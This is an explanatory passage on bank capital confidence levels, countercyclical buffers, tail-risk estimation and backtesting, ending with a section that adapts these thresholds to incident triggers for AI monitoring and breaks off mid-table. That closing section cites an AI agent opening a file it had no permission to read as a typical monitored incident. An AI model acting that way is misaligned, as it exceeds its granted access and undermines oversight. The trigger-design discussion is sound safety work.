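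### Keeping the average at 99.9 percent

Kashyap and Stein's example lowers the confidence level in recessions without raising it above normal in expansions, so banks fail more often on average. Earlier versions of a paper by the economists Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez proposed a level slightly above 99.9 percent in expansions and slightly below it in recessions, so that the long-run average stays the same.

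For the example bank, moving the confidence level by a tenth of a percentage point or less can remove about four-fifths of the swing in the capital requirement between expansions and recessions. Suppose the economy is in expansion 64.3 percent of the time and in recession 35.7 percent, as in Repullo and Suarez's model, and the regulator lowers the level to 99.8 percent in recessions. To keep the average probability of failure at 0.1 percent, the regulator has to raise the level to 99.956 percent in expansions. The requirement is then €708 million in expansions and €764 million in recessions, compared with €586 million and €879 million at a constant 99.9 percent.

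In the 2012 version of the paper, *The Procyclical Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, Repullo and Suarez drop the confidence-level experiment and look for the capital requirements that are best for society as a whole. Their economy has two **regimes**, lasting states with different loss distributions. Expansions last five years on average, with 1 percent of loans defaulting each year, and recessions last 2.8 years, with 3.6 percent defaulting. Each company needs two loans in a row and can get the second only from the bank that made the first. That bank can sell new shares before the first loan but not before the second, so losses in the first year, or a higher capital requirement in the second, limit what it can lend in the second year.

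Repullo and Suarez compared the flat capital requirement of the 1988 rules with the risk-based one of Basel II. They counted only Tier 1 capital and set the default rates so that both requirements averaged 4 percent.

| | No requirement | Flat: 4% | Risk-based: 3.2% in expansions, 5.5% in recessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second projects without a loan when a recession arrives | 3.2% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
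| Second projects without a loan, on average | 8.2% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Yearly probability that a bank fails | 6.09% | 0.86% | 0.61% |

Banks in the model prepare for recessions by holding extra capital in expansions. Under the risk-based rule, they hold 6.9 percent capital in expansions, more than twice the requirement, but one project in eight still goes without its second loan when a recession starts. Banks also fail less often under this rule, however, because it makes them hold more capital when defaults are high.

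Which effect matters more depends on what a bank failure costs everyone else. The risk-based rule beat the flat one unless that cost was below about 5 percent of the failed bank's assets, although Repullo and Suarez had expected the loss of lending to weigh heavily. At around 25 percent, the best requirements were almost identical to those of Basel II, so varying the confidence level would gain little. At higher costs, the best requirements were above Basel II's in both recessions and expansions but varied less between them. A regulator facing such costs would set the confidence level above 99.9 percent in recessions and higher still in expansions.

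This is a serious problem for the idea of simply relaxing the standard in bad times. The model supports a level below 99.9 percent only where failures have a fairly low social cost, and there it favours a wider swing in capital than Basel II produces. The result comes from a simplified economy in which demand for loans never falls, and nobody knows the true social cost of a failure. The 25 percent also excludes what the deposit insurer pays out, so the insurer's average loss of 27 percent of a failed bank's assets, cited by Jackson and colleagues, does not settle what that social cost is. Still, the model suggests raising the standard before bad times arrive rather than lowering it once they have.

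### Smoothing the estimates or the result

ECB (2009), an analysis by the European Central Bank, notes that changing default probabilities are usually considered the main reason capital requirements move with the cycle. Banks can smooth these probabilities by estimating them **through the cycle**, as an average over good and bad years, instead of at a **point in time**. Kashyap and Stein's figures suggest that this helps only partly. Credit ratings are supposed to be through-the-cycle measures, but the requirement for investment-grade borrowers still rose by 44 percent.

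Smoothing the estimates also hides information, because a bank that reports a ten-year average tells its supervisor and trading partners little about how risky its loans are today. Regulators can instead make the formula less sensitive to default probability, as the Basel Committee did when it let the correlation fall for riskier loans. Kashyap and Stein point out that a formula insensitive enough to keep capital requirements steady over the cycle also sets them too low for risky borrowers compared with safe ones.

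Gordy and Howells examined whether to smooth the formula's inputs or its output. Gordy preferred to adjust the output, according to the Risk.net article *Fed's Gordy criticises Basel II procyclicality adjustment*. Under this approach, called counter-cyclical indexing, banks keep their current estimates and publish the resulting capital figure, and the regulator announces how much of it they must hold. In a downturn, for example, the regulator might accept less than the usual 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. Kashyap and Stein note that lowering this ratio is equivalent to moving to a lower risk curve, so indexing varies the confidence level without changing the formula.

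Estrella's full model, which leads to a different remedy, adds a cost for raising capital or returning it to shareholders, so the bank adjusts only gradually. The bank lets its capital run down in a downturn and rebuilds it in the upturn. Value-at-risk (VaR) is highest when expected losses are highest. As a result, the best level of capital follows VaR with a delay of about a quarter of a cycle, or a little over a year in a five-year cycle. A minimum based on current VaR therefore binds hardest when a well-run bank would be letting its capital fall.

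Estrella suggested setting the minimum with downturns in mind and relying on supervisors to keep banks well above it in expansions. He also suggested applying the rule to the new capital a bank raises rather than to its total. A bank with losses would have to raise a set fraction of what it needed for a full recovery, and could spread the rest over time. American banks seem to behave roughly like this. Between 1984 and 1999, each additional dollar of losses went with about 66 cents more in new capital or withheld dividends, and about 36 cents less in total capital. These estimates come from only 16 yearly observations, and they describe what banks did rather than what was best for the economy.

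### The countercyclical buffer

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities raise it when credit is growing too fast and cut it during financial stress. Under BIS guidelines, they can also use a newer variant that applies to one kind of lending, such as home loans.

BIS's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* provides a starting point for setting the buffer, called the credit-to-GDP guide. An authority divides total credit to companies and households by the country's GDP and compares the ratio with its long-term trend. If the ratio is less than 2 percentage points above trend, the guide gives a buffer of zero. The buffer then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points above trend, so a ratio 6 points above trend gives 1.25 percent. Banks get up to a year's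 notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

Risk-weighted assets are 12.5 times the formula's capital, or €7.3 billion for the example bank in an expansion. The full buffer would add €183 million and bring the bank's capital to €769 million, the same amount the formula would require at a confidence level of 99.97 percent. The table compares the full buffer with the other rules. The failure rates are based on the assumptions that the Basel model is right, that the bank holds only the capital required, and that 64.3 percent of years are expansions.

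| Rule | Requirement in expansion | Requirement in recession | Average yearly probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% throughout | €586 million | €879 million | 0.10% |
| 99.9%, then 99.4% (capital held flat) | €586 million | €586 million | 0.28% |
| 99.9%, then 99.5% | €586 million | €615 million | 0.24% |
| 99.956%, then 99.8% | €708 million | €764 million | 0.10% |
| 99.9% plus full buffer, then no buffer | €769 million | €879 million | 0.05% |

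With the buffer, the bank has to find €110 million instead of €293 million when the recession arrives, not counting what it needs to replace its losses. The official standard also never falls below 99.9 percent. In return, the bank holds more capital in every good year.

Critics have questioned whether the credit gap suits the buffer's purpose, whether authorities can measure it properly, and how well it predicts crises, especially in emerging economies. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept many of these criticisms but argue that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. The gap is only a guide, and authorities do not have to follow it. European law uses "guided discretion", which an EU text published by the legal database Lexaris describes as combining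 a rule with the authority's own judgment. ECB (2019) reviewed how euro area countries had set their buffers and found that these countries had run into limitations with the credit gap and used other indicators alongside it.

A falling credit gap is also a poor signal for releasing the buffer. GDP drops quickly in a recession while companies still owe what they borrowed, so the ratio of credit to GDP can rise just as banks need relief. ESRB (2024), a compliance report by the European Systemic Risk Board, accordingly assesses countries against separate recommendations on indicators for building up the buffer and on indicators for keeping, reducing or releasing it.

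The buffer had its first broad test in March 2020. As the pandemic spread, the Bank of England cut the UK rate from 1 percent to zero and dropped a planned rise to 2 percent. Sweden's financial regulator cut its rate from 2.5 percent to zero. The United States had nothing to release, because the Federal Reserve had never set its rate above zero. The shock had not come from a credit boom, so a country that followed the guide mechanically might have had no buffer either. The UK and Sweden later raised their rates to 2 percent, where they remained in 2025. Both countries now treat that rate as normal when risks are neither high nor low. In practice, the buffer has become more a reserve for unforeseen shocks than a response to measured credit growth.

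### Knowing the regime in time

In Repullo and Suarez's model, everyone can see whether the economy is in an expansion or a recession, but real regulators find out late. The National Bureau of Economic Research announced only in December 2008, after Lehman Brothers had failed, that an American recession had begun in December 2007.

Switching late can do more harm than not switching. Suppose the regulator uses 99.956 percent in expansions and 99.8 percent in recessions, but keeps the expansion level for the first year of a recession. The example bank would then need capital of 10.1 percent, or €1,014 million, compared with €879 million if the level had stayed at 99.9 percent. A regulator who switches too early lets the bank enter the recession with only €488 million. Any threshold that changes with conditions, including one for AI incidents, carries the same danger if those conditions are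 hard to observe.

Kashyap and Stein considered a mechanical trigger, such as lowering the required ratio from 8 to 6 percent whenever GDP growth falls below a set rate. Anyone could check it, but GDP is only loosely related to the scarcity of bank capital, and statisticians publish it late and then revise it. They also suggested, only as brainstorming, that the regulator auction certificates that each let a bank fall, say, $1 million short of its requirement for a year. A rising price would show that capital was scarce, and the regulator could respond by selling more certificates. The auction would measure the scarcity that their theory depends on, without waiting for anyone to declare a recession.

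A flexible rule could also give regulators an excuse to go easy on failing banks. Kashyap and Stein answer that a rule too strict to enforce in a severe recession creates the same risk, because regulators will relax it case by case. Writing down the size of the reduction in advance limits their freedom. This is a good argument for a fixed schedule but a weaker one for a buffer that authorities release at their own discretion.

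Trading partners, such as those in the swap market, might not accept the lower level either. If they insist on the same safety in a crisis, a lower official minimum frees no capital. Gordy's proposal would even give them the full risk-based figure, so they could judge a bank's strength themselves. Markets have less reason to object to a rule that makes banks hold extra capital before a crisis, because a bank can draw on the extra capital and still meet the usual standard.

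### Errors and feedback

All of these schemes take the estimated loss distribution as given and adjust something else. In *Pro-Cyclicality of Traditional Risk Measurements*, Bräutigam, Dacorogna and Kratz (2019) tested how good such estimates are, using daily returns on 11 national stock indices from 1987 to 2018. Each month, they compared the VaR calculated from the previous year's returns with the VaR of the following year. The historical figure was on average only about 7 percent too low at the 99 percent level, but individual estimates had large errors in both directions.

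In calm markets, the following year's VaR for the S&P 500 was sometimes more than three times the historical figure. At the height of a crisis, it could be less than half. VaR from a very turbulent year always overstated the risk of the next one. Calm years were a less consistent guide, because some were followed by more calm. Bräutigam and colleagues traced part of the pattern to volatility, which comes in clusters and then returns to normal. They also found a weaker version of the pattern in simulated data without clusters. A year that happens to look calm gives a low estimate, and the next year will probably look more ordinary. So even if the true risk never changed, a rule based on last year's data would tend to tighten after an unlucky year and relax after a lucky one.

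A higher confidence level in good times can't make up for errors of this size. Across the 11 indices, VaR at 99 percent averaged about 1.7 times VaR at 95 percent. A bank whose estimate was too low by a factor of three would still have been far short after moving from 95 to 99 percent. Loan portfolios differ from stock indices, and credit losses build up more slowly, but the comparison shows why regulators should check the estimated distribution before they argue about which quantile to use.

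Rules can also help create the cycle they respond to. In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) model a bank that sets its **leverage**, the ratio of its assets to its capital, according to how much prices have moved in roughly the past two years. If returns follow a bell curve and the bank keeps VaR at a fixed confidence level, its permitted leverage is inversely proportional to volatility, so the limit doubles when volatility halves.

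In a calm period, the bank borrows more and buys more assets. This pushes prices up gently and keeps measured volatility low, so it can borrow still more. Eventually its leverage is so high that a small rise in volatility forces it to sell. Prices fall, volatility jumps and the bank has to keep selling until a second investor, who buys when prices are low, stops the crash. In the model this repeats every 10 to 15 years, even without an outside shock.

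Reversing the rule, so that the bank may take on more leverage when volatility is high, did not solve the problem. At high leverage, the model mostly went straight from stability to complete breakdown, because buying in volatile markets pushed up both prices and volatility. The Basel approach worked best when banks were small and had little leverage, and when most volatility came from outside the banking system. Nearly constant leverage worked better when banks were large or had high leverage.

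The model is crude. Its bank has leverage of about 6, while real banks often have about 20, and its reversed rule responds to market volatility, whereas the Basel III buffer responds to credit growth. It therefore doesn't show that the buffer is dangerous, but it does show that a countercyclical rule can be too strong, and that the speed of adjustment matters as well as its direction. When Aymanns and colleagues made the bank move towards its target more slowly, the system remained stable at much higher leverage. Slowing only the reductions in leverage also helped, which is an argument for giving banks time to rebuild their capital after a crisis, whatever the confidence level.

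## What to do when a tail quantile cannot be estimated reliably

Whether a regulator fixes the confidence level or varies it with the cycle, someone has to estimate the loss at that level. At 99.9 percent over one year, the estimate has to come from a model. Models that give similar losses for ordinary years can differ by a factor of four on the one-in-1,000-year loss, and past losses are rarely enough to tell which model is right.

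### How precise an estimate can be

The simplest way to estimate a quantile is to rank past losses and take the one at the right position. The **standard error**, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true quantile, is approximately

√(p × (1 − p) / n) / f

Here p is the confidence level, n is the number of independent observations, and f is the loss distribution's density near the quantile, measured as probability per €1 million of loss. The square root gives the sampling error in the share of years with losses below the quantile, and dividing by f converts that error into euros.

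With 1,000 independent years and a confidence level of 99.9 percent, the square root is 0.1 percentage points. If the Basel formula describes the example bank correctly, each €1 million of loss around its value-at-risk (VaR) of €631 million accounts for about 0.00069 percentage points of probability. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a standard error of about €145 million, or 23 percent of the VaR.

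| Confidence level | VaR | Expected years beyond it, out of 1,000 | Standard error with 1,000 years | Years needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | €167 million | 50 | €12 million | 510 |
| 99% | €329 million | 10 | €36 million | 1,200 |
| 99.9% | €631 million | 1 | €145 million | 5,300 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that many observations lie on both sides of the quantile. In 37 percent of 1,000-year samples, no year would be worse than the true 99.9 percent VaR.

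Real records are far shorter. *The measure of model risk in credit capital requirements* (Baviera, 2020) uses data from the rating agency Moody's for the 37 years from 1983 to 2019. On average, 1.59 percent of all rated companies defaulted each year, and the rate in the worst year was 5.0 percent. For loans with the same average, the Basel formula puts the default rate in the one-in-1,000 year at 17.3 percent, more than three times the worst on record. A 37-year record has less than a 4 percent chance of including a year that bad, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether 17.3 percent is right.

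### What a clean record proves

Suppose a bank's losses have never exceeded its capital. If the true probability of such a breach is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record, we can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

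p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 95 percent confidence, the yearly probability of a breach is no higher than about 3/n. For 99.9 percent confidence, the right-hand side becomes ln(0.001), or −6.9, and the bound rises to 6.9/n.

To show that it breaches no more than once in 1,000 years, a bank therefore needs about 3,000 years without a breach at 95 percent confidence, or about 6,900 at 99.9 percent. If it has had one breach, it needs about 4,700 years at 95 percent confidence. Even if all 37 of its actual years were free of breaches, it could claim only, at 95 percent confidence, that its yearly probability of a breach is below about 8 percent.

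This calculation involves two confidence levels that are easy to confuse. The bank's capital should be enough 99.9 percent of the time, and the 95 percent level describes how strong the evidence for that claim is. Whoever judges the evidence has to choose the second level separately.

Pooling records from many banks does not solve the shortage of tail data, because a severe recession hits all the banks at once. In the Basel model, 100 banks with identical, well-diversified loans would all breach in the same years. Thirty years of their records would contain 3,000 bank-years but only 30 independent observations.

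### Daily losses are easier to check

A bank that trades securities can learn much faster because it gets a new observation every trading day. If the days were independent, even a 99.9 percent claim about daily losses would need only about 12 years without a loss above the claimed limit. Regulators ask for 99 percent, which they can check every year by **backtesting**, or comparing the bank's VaR with its actual results.

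The supervisor counts how often losses exceeded the daily VaR in the last 250 trading days. An accurate model would have 2.5 breaches on average. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the count into three zones, often called a traffic light: green for up to four breaches, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Amber begins at the lowest count for which an accurate model would have that many breaches or fewer at least 95 percent of the time. Red begins where that probability reaches 99.99 percent. The probabilities below follow from the committee's table.

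| Share of days the VaR really covers | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the permitted number of breaches has a 44 percent chance of a green result. Starting the amber zone at four breaches would reduce that chance to 26 percent, but it would raise the false alarm rate for accurate models from 11 to 24 percent. The committee found no single boundary that kept both errors low, so it created the amber zone, where the supervisor asks for more information before acting.

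The multiplier on a bank's capital requirement for market risk rises with the number of breaches, from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98 percent of days. If losses follow a bell curve, the 99 percent quantile is about 13 percent larger than the 98 percent one, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. The committee also took into account that extreme losses may be more common than a bell curve implies.

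The Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced the test and acknowledged its limited power to tell good models from bad ones. The committee still preferred a clear but imperfect test to pure judgment. The test also assumes that breaches are independent, although in practice they often cluster. It covers only one-day losses, because over longer periods a bank changes its portfolio so much that the result no longer matches the positions it had measured.

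A similar test of yearly credit losses would be almost useless. A bank with a true breach probability of 0.1 percent has a 97 percent chance of going 30 years without a breach. If the true probability were 1 percent, ten times the official figure, the chance would still be 74 percent.

### How much the model matters

Rutkowski and Tarca (2016), in *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk*, tested how much the Basel formula's result depends on its bell-curve assumption. They used data from Australia's banking regulator to build a portfolio representing the loans of the country's four largest banks at the end of 2012. The formula gave the portfolio's 99.9 percent VaR as 2.18 percent of the loans, and a simulation of a million years under the same assumptions gave 2.19 percent.

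They then changed the **copula**, the part of a model that describes how separate risks combine. The Basel formula uses a Gaussian copula, under which borrowers become less and less likely to fail together as events get more extreme. A t-copula adds a second random draw that stretches every borrower's score in the same year. Occasionally the stretch is large and many borrowers default at once, which happens more often when a setting called the degrees of freedom is low.

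At a confidence level of 90 percent, the Gaussian and t-copulas gave similar losses. At 99.9 percent, a t-copula with 10 degrees of freedom gave a VaR more than twice the Gaussian one, and a t-copula with 3 degrees of freedom gave one more than four times as large. Errors in the correlations mattered less, since changing every correlation by 20 percent changed the capital by roughly 20 percent.

If the example bank's VaR doubled in the same way, it would be €1.26 billion. The regulator would have to raise the confidence level to about 99.998 percent to get that amount from the Gaussian formula. The choice of copula can therefore matter much more than the choice between 99.9 and 99.97 percent. Rutkowski and Tarca note that setting the degrees of freedom is difficult and partly subjective. The models differ most in the tail, where banks have the fewest observations.

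The formula treats the default probability and the loss given default as known numbers, but they are uncertain too. Baviera drew 10 million random combinations of the two, with the spread found in the Moody's data. The table gives the extra capital required at 99.9 percent when both vary.

| What varies | All rated companies | Lower-rated companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss given default | 6% | 9% |
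| Default probability | 12% | 29% |
| Both, independently | 19% | 40% |
| Both, linked as in the data | 38% | 66% |

The link between the number of defaults and the loss on each one matters most. Creditors lost more per default in years when more companies defaulted, probably because many failed companies' assets came up for sale at once. A 38 percent increase would raise the example bank's capital from €586 million to €811 million.

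That figure is probably too high. Baviera measured uncertainty by how much default rates and losses varied from year to year, but the formula's common factor already represents much of the variation in default rates. The uncertainty in an average over 37 independent years would be about a sixth of the year-to-year variation. The Basel rules also require banks to estimate loss given default for a downturn, whereas Baviera started from the long-run average. Defaults and losses are linked, but how large a margin this justifies is less certain.

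By contrast, assuming an infinitely large portfolio does little harm. *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution* (Van der Burgt, 2026) derived a correction for portfolios of limited size and found that it mattered only below about 100 borrowers.

Small portfolios have another problem, even when a bank calculates the quantile exactly. In *Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025), Bonollo, Grasselli and colleagues studied the default risk charge, a one-year 99.9 percent VaR for defaults among the securities a bank trades. For the 31 largest borrowers in a portfolio, they calculated the probability of each of the about 2.1 billion possible combinations of defaults, which removed any simulation error.

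Near the 99.9 percent quantile, neighbouring combinations of defaults involved quite different borrowers but produced almost identical losses of about €160.97 million. A tiny change in one default probability could move the quantile to a different combination while barely changing the charge. The charge was stable in this case, but the combination at the quantile would have been an almost arbitrary guide to which defaults a manager should guard against.

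In a concentrated portfolio, a small change in the default probability can make the VaR jump. Suppose a bank has a single loan and would lose €100 million if the borrower defaulted. The 99.9 percent VaR is zero if the default probability is 0.09 percent and €100 million if it is 0.11 percent. The bank could not distinguish between those two probabilities using any historical record.

### Old data or too few data

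The calculations so far assume that every year's losses come from the same distribution. If losses follow different distributions in expansions and recessions, a bank has even fewer relevant years for estimating its risk in a recession. In Repullo and Suarez's model, the economy is in recession about 36 percent of the time, so 37 years would include about 13 recession years. If none of the 13 had a breach, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability of a breach in a recession would be 21 percent, compared with 8 percent for a whole record without a breach. The bank has to choose between a looser bound based only on recession years and a tighter one based mostly on years from a different distribution.

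*Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (Schmitt, 2026) tested a compromise on daily US stock market returns. It uses **conformal calibration**, which corrects a forecast using its past errors. Each day, the method takes a VaR forecast from any model, measures how far actual losses were above or below earlier forecasts, and adds a buffer that would have covered about 99 percent of those errors. One version gives more weight to recent errors. Another also gives more weight to errors from days when the market was about as volatile as it is now.

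Schmitt tuned the methods on earlier data and tested them on 1,751 trading days from January 2018 to December 2024, a period that includes the pandemic crash. The target was a breach on 1 percent of days.

| Original forecast | No correction | Weighted by recency | Weighted by recency and similar volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses over the last 500 days | 1.83% | 0.86% | 0.63% |
| Statistical model of volatility | 1.94% | 0.86% | 0.63% |
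| Machine-learning model | 4.05% | 0.91% | 0.80% |

The weights mattered most in turbulent markets. For the forecast based on the last 500 days, breaches occurred on 3.14 percent of the most volatile fifth of days when the correction weighted all the errors in its window equally. Giving more weight to recent errors reduced this to 1.14 percent, and also giving more weight to errors from days with similar volatility reduced it to 0.86 percent. But the average VaR rose from 3.4 percent of the portfolio's value without correction to 4.9 percent with recency weighting and 5.2 percent with both. The volatility model already adapted to turbulent markets, so weighting by similarity mainly increased its VaR.

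Focusing on the most relevant days leaves fewer observations to learn from. When Schmitt made the weights halve roughly every 70 trading days instead of every 350, breaches fell to 0.29 percent, but the average VaR rose to 7.4 percent. The method also corrects for small samples. At the 99 percent level, if the past errors have a combined weight of less than 99 full observations, the buffer equals the largest error on record. At 99.9 percent, the minimum weight rises to 999. A trading desk can collect that many observations in about four years, but a bank with one credit loss figure a year cannot.

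Conformal calibration also could not fully repair a poor model. Breaches of the 500-day forecast still clustered after every correction Schmitt tried. A bank can have the right number of breaches on average and still suffer most of them in the same few weeks.

### A lower quantile or a tail average

A regulator can estimate something easier, extrapolate, add a margin or stop using the model. None of these remedies supplies the missing observations, and the best choice depends on which part of the estimate is weakest.

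One option is to estimate a lower quantile and multiply it. *Asset Allocation under the Basel Accord Risk Measures* (Wen, Peng and colleagues, 2013) explains that before the 2008 crisis, a bank's capital for market risk was usually at least three times its ten-day VaR at 99 percent, averaged over 60 days. Estimating the 99 percent quantile takes far less data than estimating the 99.9 percent one, and supervisors can backtest one-day VaR at that lower level.

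The multiplier then has to substitute for an estimate of the tail's shape. If losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 99.9 percent quantile is 1.33 times the 99 percent one. For the example bank's loans, the ratio under the Basel formula is 1.92. A multiplier of three is enough in both cases and would require the bank to cover losses of €987 million. But three was not enough in the crisis, when, according to Wen and colleagues, banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital the rule had required. This was partly because the VaR was estimated from calm years.

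Expected shortfall averages the losses in the tail instead of relying on a single point. The newer market-risk rules use expected shortfall at 97.5 percent instead of VaR at 99 percent, as Bonollo and colleagues describe. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,000 observations, expected shortfall averages the 25 largest losses, while VaR depends on the few nearest the cut-off. Expected shortfall also changes more smoothly. In the single-loan example, raising the default probability from 0.09 to 0.11 percent raises expected shortfall at 99.9 percent from €90 million to €100 million, while VaR at the same level jumps from zero to €100 million.

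Expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond the VaR, depends on the size of the very worst losses, which is even harder to estimate than the quantile. Wen and colleagues report that the committee proposed a level below 99 percent because expected shortfall is hard to estimate at high levels. It is also harder to backtest, because a single day's result can show whether a loss exceeded the VaR but not whether the estimated average beyond it was right. The rules therefore still use VaR for backtesting. Expected shortfall suits a regulator who has a fair number of large losses to average, but it helps little when there are none.

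### Extrapolating the tail

**Extreme value theory** tries to estimate losses beyond the data from the largest losses in the data. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. An analyst fits such a curve to the losses above the threshold and extends it. If a share s of losses exceeds the threshold u, the VaR at confidence level p is

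VaR = u + (β/ξ) × [((1 − p)/s)^(−ξ) − 1]

β sets the scale of the excess losses, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the tail thins out quickly, as it does for a bell curve. The larger ξ is, the more common enormous losses are.

Losses exceed €191 million in 38 of the example bank's 1,000 simulated years, so the threshold u is €191 million and the share s of years above it is 3.8 percent. The bank's 99 percent VaR is €330 million, and all three curves in the table pass through that figure.

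| Shape (ξ) | Scale (β) | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €104 million | €330 million | €570 million |
| 0.2 | €91 million | €330 million | €677 million |
| 0.4 | €79 million | €330 million | €838 million |

With 38 losses above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is about (1 + 0.2)/√38, or 0.19. All three curves are therefore consistent with the data, even though their 99.9 percent VaRs differ by almost half.

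Extreme value theory fits a curve only to losses above a threshold, so the middle of the distribution doesn't determine the shape of the tail. An analyst can also state how uncertain the result is. Researchers have used the theory to forecast rare outputs of language models. But the threshold is hard to choose, because a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the curve and a high one leaves too few losses to fit. The theory also assumes that the future tail will resemble the past one. It works best with dozens or hundreds of large losses from a stable process, which 37 yearly default rates don't provide.

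### Scenarios, margins and floors

A stress scenario replaces the quantile with a specific bad event. For example, a regulator could combine the worst default rate in Baviera's data, 5.0 percent, with the worst loss given default, 78.8 percent. The example bank would lose €394 million in that scenario. The calculation needs no correlation or copula, and managers can discuss whether the scenario is severe enough.

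A scenario does not come with a probability. Bonollo and colleagues point out that regulators want scenarios that are extreme yet plausible, but that even regulators struggle to find them. Banks have a similar difficulty when they set internal limits on risk. According to Bonollo and colleagues, most banks take the highest VaR they have recorded and perhaps add 10 to 20 percent, and they have no common method for justifying the result to supervisors.

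Regulators can also combine a scenario with a quantile. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the Basel Committee required banks to calculate a second VaR as if markets were under similar stress, and to add it to the ordinary one. This made requirements less procyclical, because the stressed figure does not fall when markets are calm. Together with other rule changes, it more than doubled the capital large banks needed for trading. The method protects well against a repeat of the chosen crisis, but a different kind of crisis could hit other parts of the portfolio.

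If a regulator trusts the model but not its inputs, a margin for error is simpler. Baviera recommends multiplying the formula's result by at least 1.4, which would give the example bank €820 million of capital. Basel II included a scaling factor for credit risk, which Basel III removed. A fixed factor leaves the ranking of loans unchanged, but it adds the same percentage whether a bank has good data or almost none, and 1.4 would not be enough if the t-copula with 10 degrees of freedom were right.

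Basel III instead limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital. Its **output floor** requires total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. Suppose the standardised approach would require the example bank to hold 8 percent capital, or €800 million. The floor is then €580 million, just below the €586 million from the formula. If the bank halved its estimate of the default probability to 0.5 percent, the formula would require only €417 million, but the bank would still have to hold €580 million.

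The floor limits the damage from an optimistic model without anyone having to prove that the model is wrong. But it can weaken the incentive to avoid risk. A bank whose loans have a true default probability of 0.5 percent could switch to loans with nearly twice that probability without needing more capital. Van der Burgt concludes that the current formula with the floor is prudent enough, but bases this on a comparison with the correction for small portfolios. The comparison leaves out the t-copula, which could make a far bigger difference.

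### Giving up the model

The Basel Committee went further with operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, human error and failed systems. These losses resemble AI incidents more closely than loan losses do, because they come from separate events that vary greatly in severity. Under the advanced measurement approach, Basel II let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for operational risk. That capital again had to cover a year's losses with a probability of 99.9 percent.

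A typical model draws a random number of events for the year and a random loss for each one. Suppose a bank averages 20 recordable events a year. When a few huge losses dominate, a very bad year usually comes from one event, so estimating the one-in-1,000 year means estimating roughly a one-in-20,000 event, but ten years of records contain only about 200 events. Banks filled the gap with data from other banks and expert judgment, but different reasonable choices led to very different amounts of capital.

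The committee concluded that the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare, and replaced them with one standardised formula. The formula starts from the business indicator, a measure based mainly on a bank's income. The starting amount of capital is 12 percent of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15 percent of the next €29 billion and 18 percent of the rest. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion would start at €270 million. The formula then adjusts this amount for the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. If they averaged €18 million, the amount would stay the same. If they averaged €36 million, it would rise to €335 million.

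The formula is easy to check, and a bank can't lower its requirement by choosing a more favourable distribution. But capital responds only weakly to risk. Here, doubling the losses raises capital by 24 percent. National regulators may also leave past losses out of the calculation, as the European Union has done, and a bank that fixes a serious weakness then gets no reduction. The requirement no longer comes from an estimate of the 99.9 percent quantile, so nobody can say how likely the capital is to be enough.

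South African banks had to comply with the new approach by July 2025, according to *Revised operational risk framework (Basel III)* (2025), a summary by the South African business association BLSA. But banks don't have to discard their old models. *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024), from the operational risk industry association ORX, reports that many banks see a chance to adapt them for day-to-day risk management. A model that is too unreliable to set a legal requirement can still help a bank compare its risks and decide which to reduce.

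## Turning a confidence level into an AI trigger

A developer that adopts a 99.9 percent confidence level still has to decide what it wants to be confident about. It can require strong evidence that the risk has risen before it stops work, or strong evidence that the risk is acceptable before it continues. A higher confidence level makes the developer stop later under the first rule and sooner under the second. Bank capital works like the second rule, so a number copied from banking has the opposite effect when used in the first.

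A **baseline trigger** fires when the incident count exceeds a high quantile of its usual distribution. An **upper-bound trigger** fires when the upper confidence bound on the risk exceeds the **risk tolerance**, which is the highest probability or rate of a given harm that the decision-maker accepts. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Comparing incidents with a normal week

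Suppose a developer's monitors record an average of two minor incidents a week, such as an AI agent opening a file it had no permission to read. If the incidents are independent and equally likely at any time, the weekly count follows a **Poisson distribution**, in which the probability of exactly k incidents is

e^(−2) × 2^k / k!

The count is five or lower in 98.3 percent of weeks and six or lower in 99.5 percent, so a 99 percent trigger fires at seven. The count is seven or lower in 99.89 percent of weeks, just short of 99.9, so a 99.9 percent trigger fires at nine.

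| Confidence level | Fires at | False alarms at the normal rate | Average wait if the rate doubles | Average wait if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 incidents | One every 60 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 99% | 7 incidents | One every 4 years | 9 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
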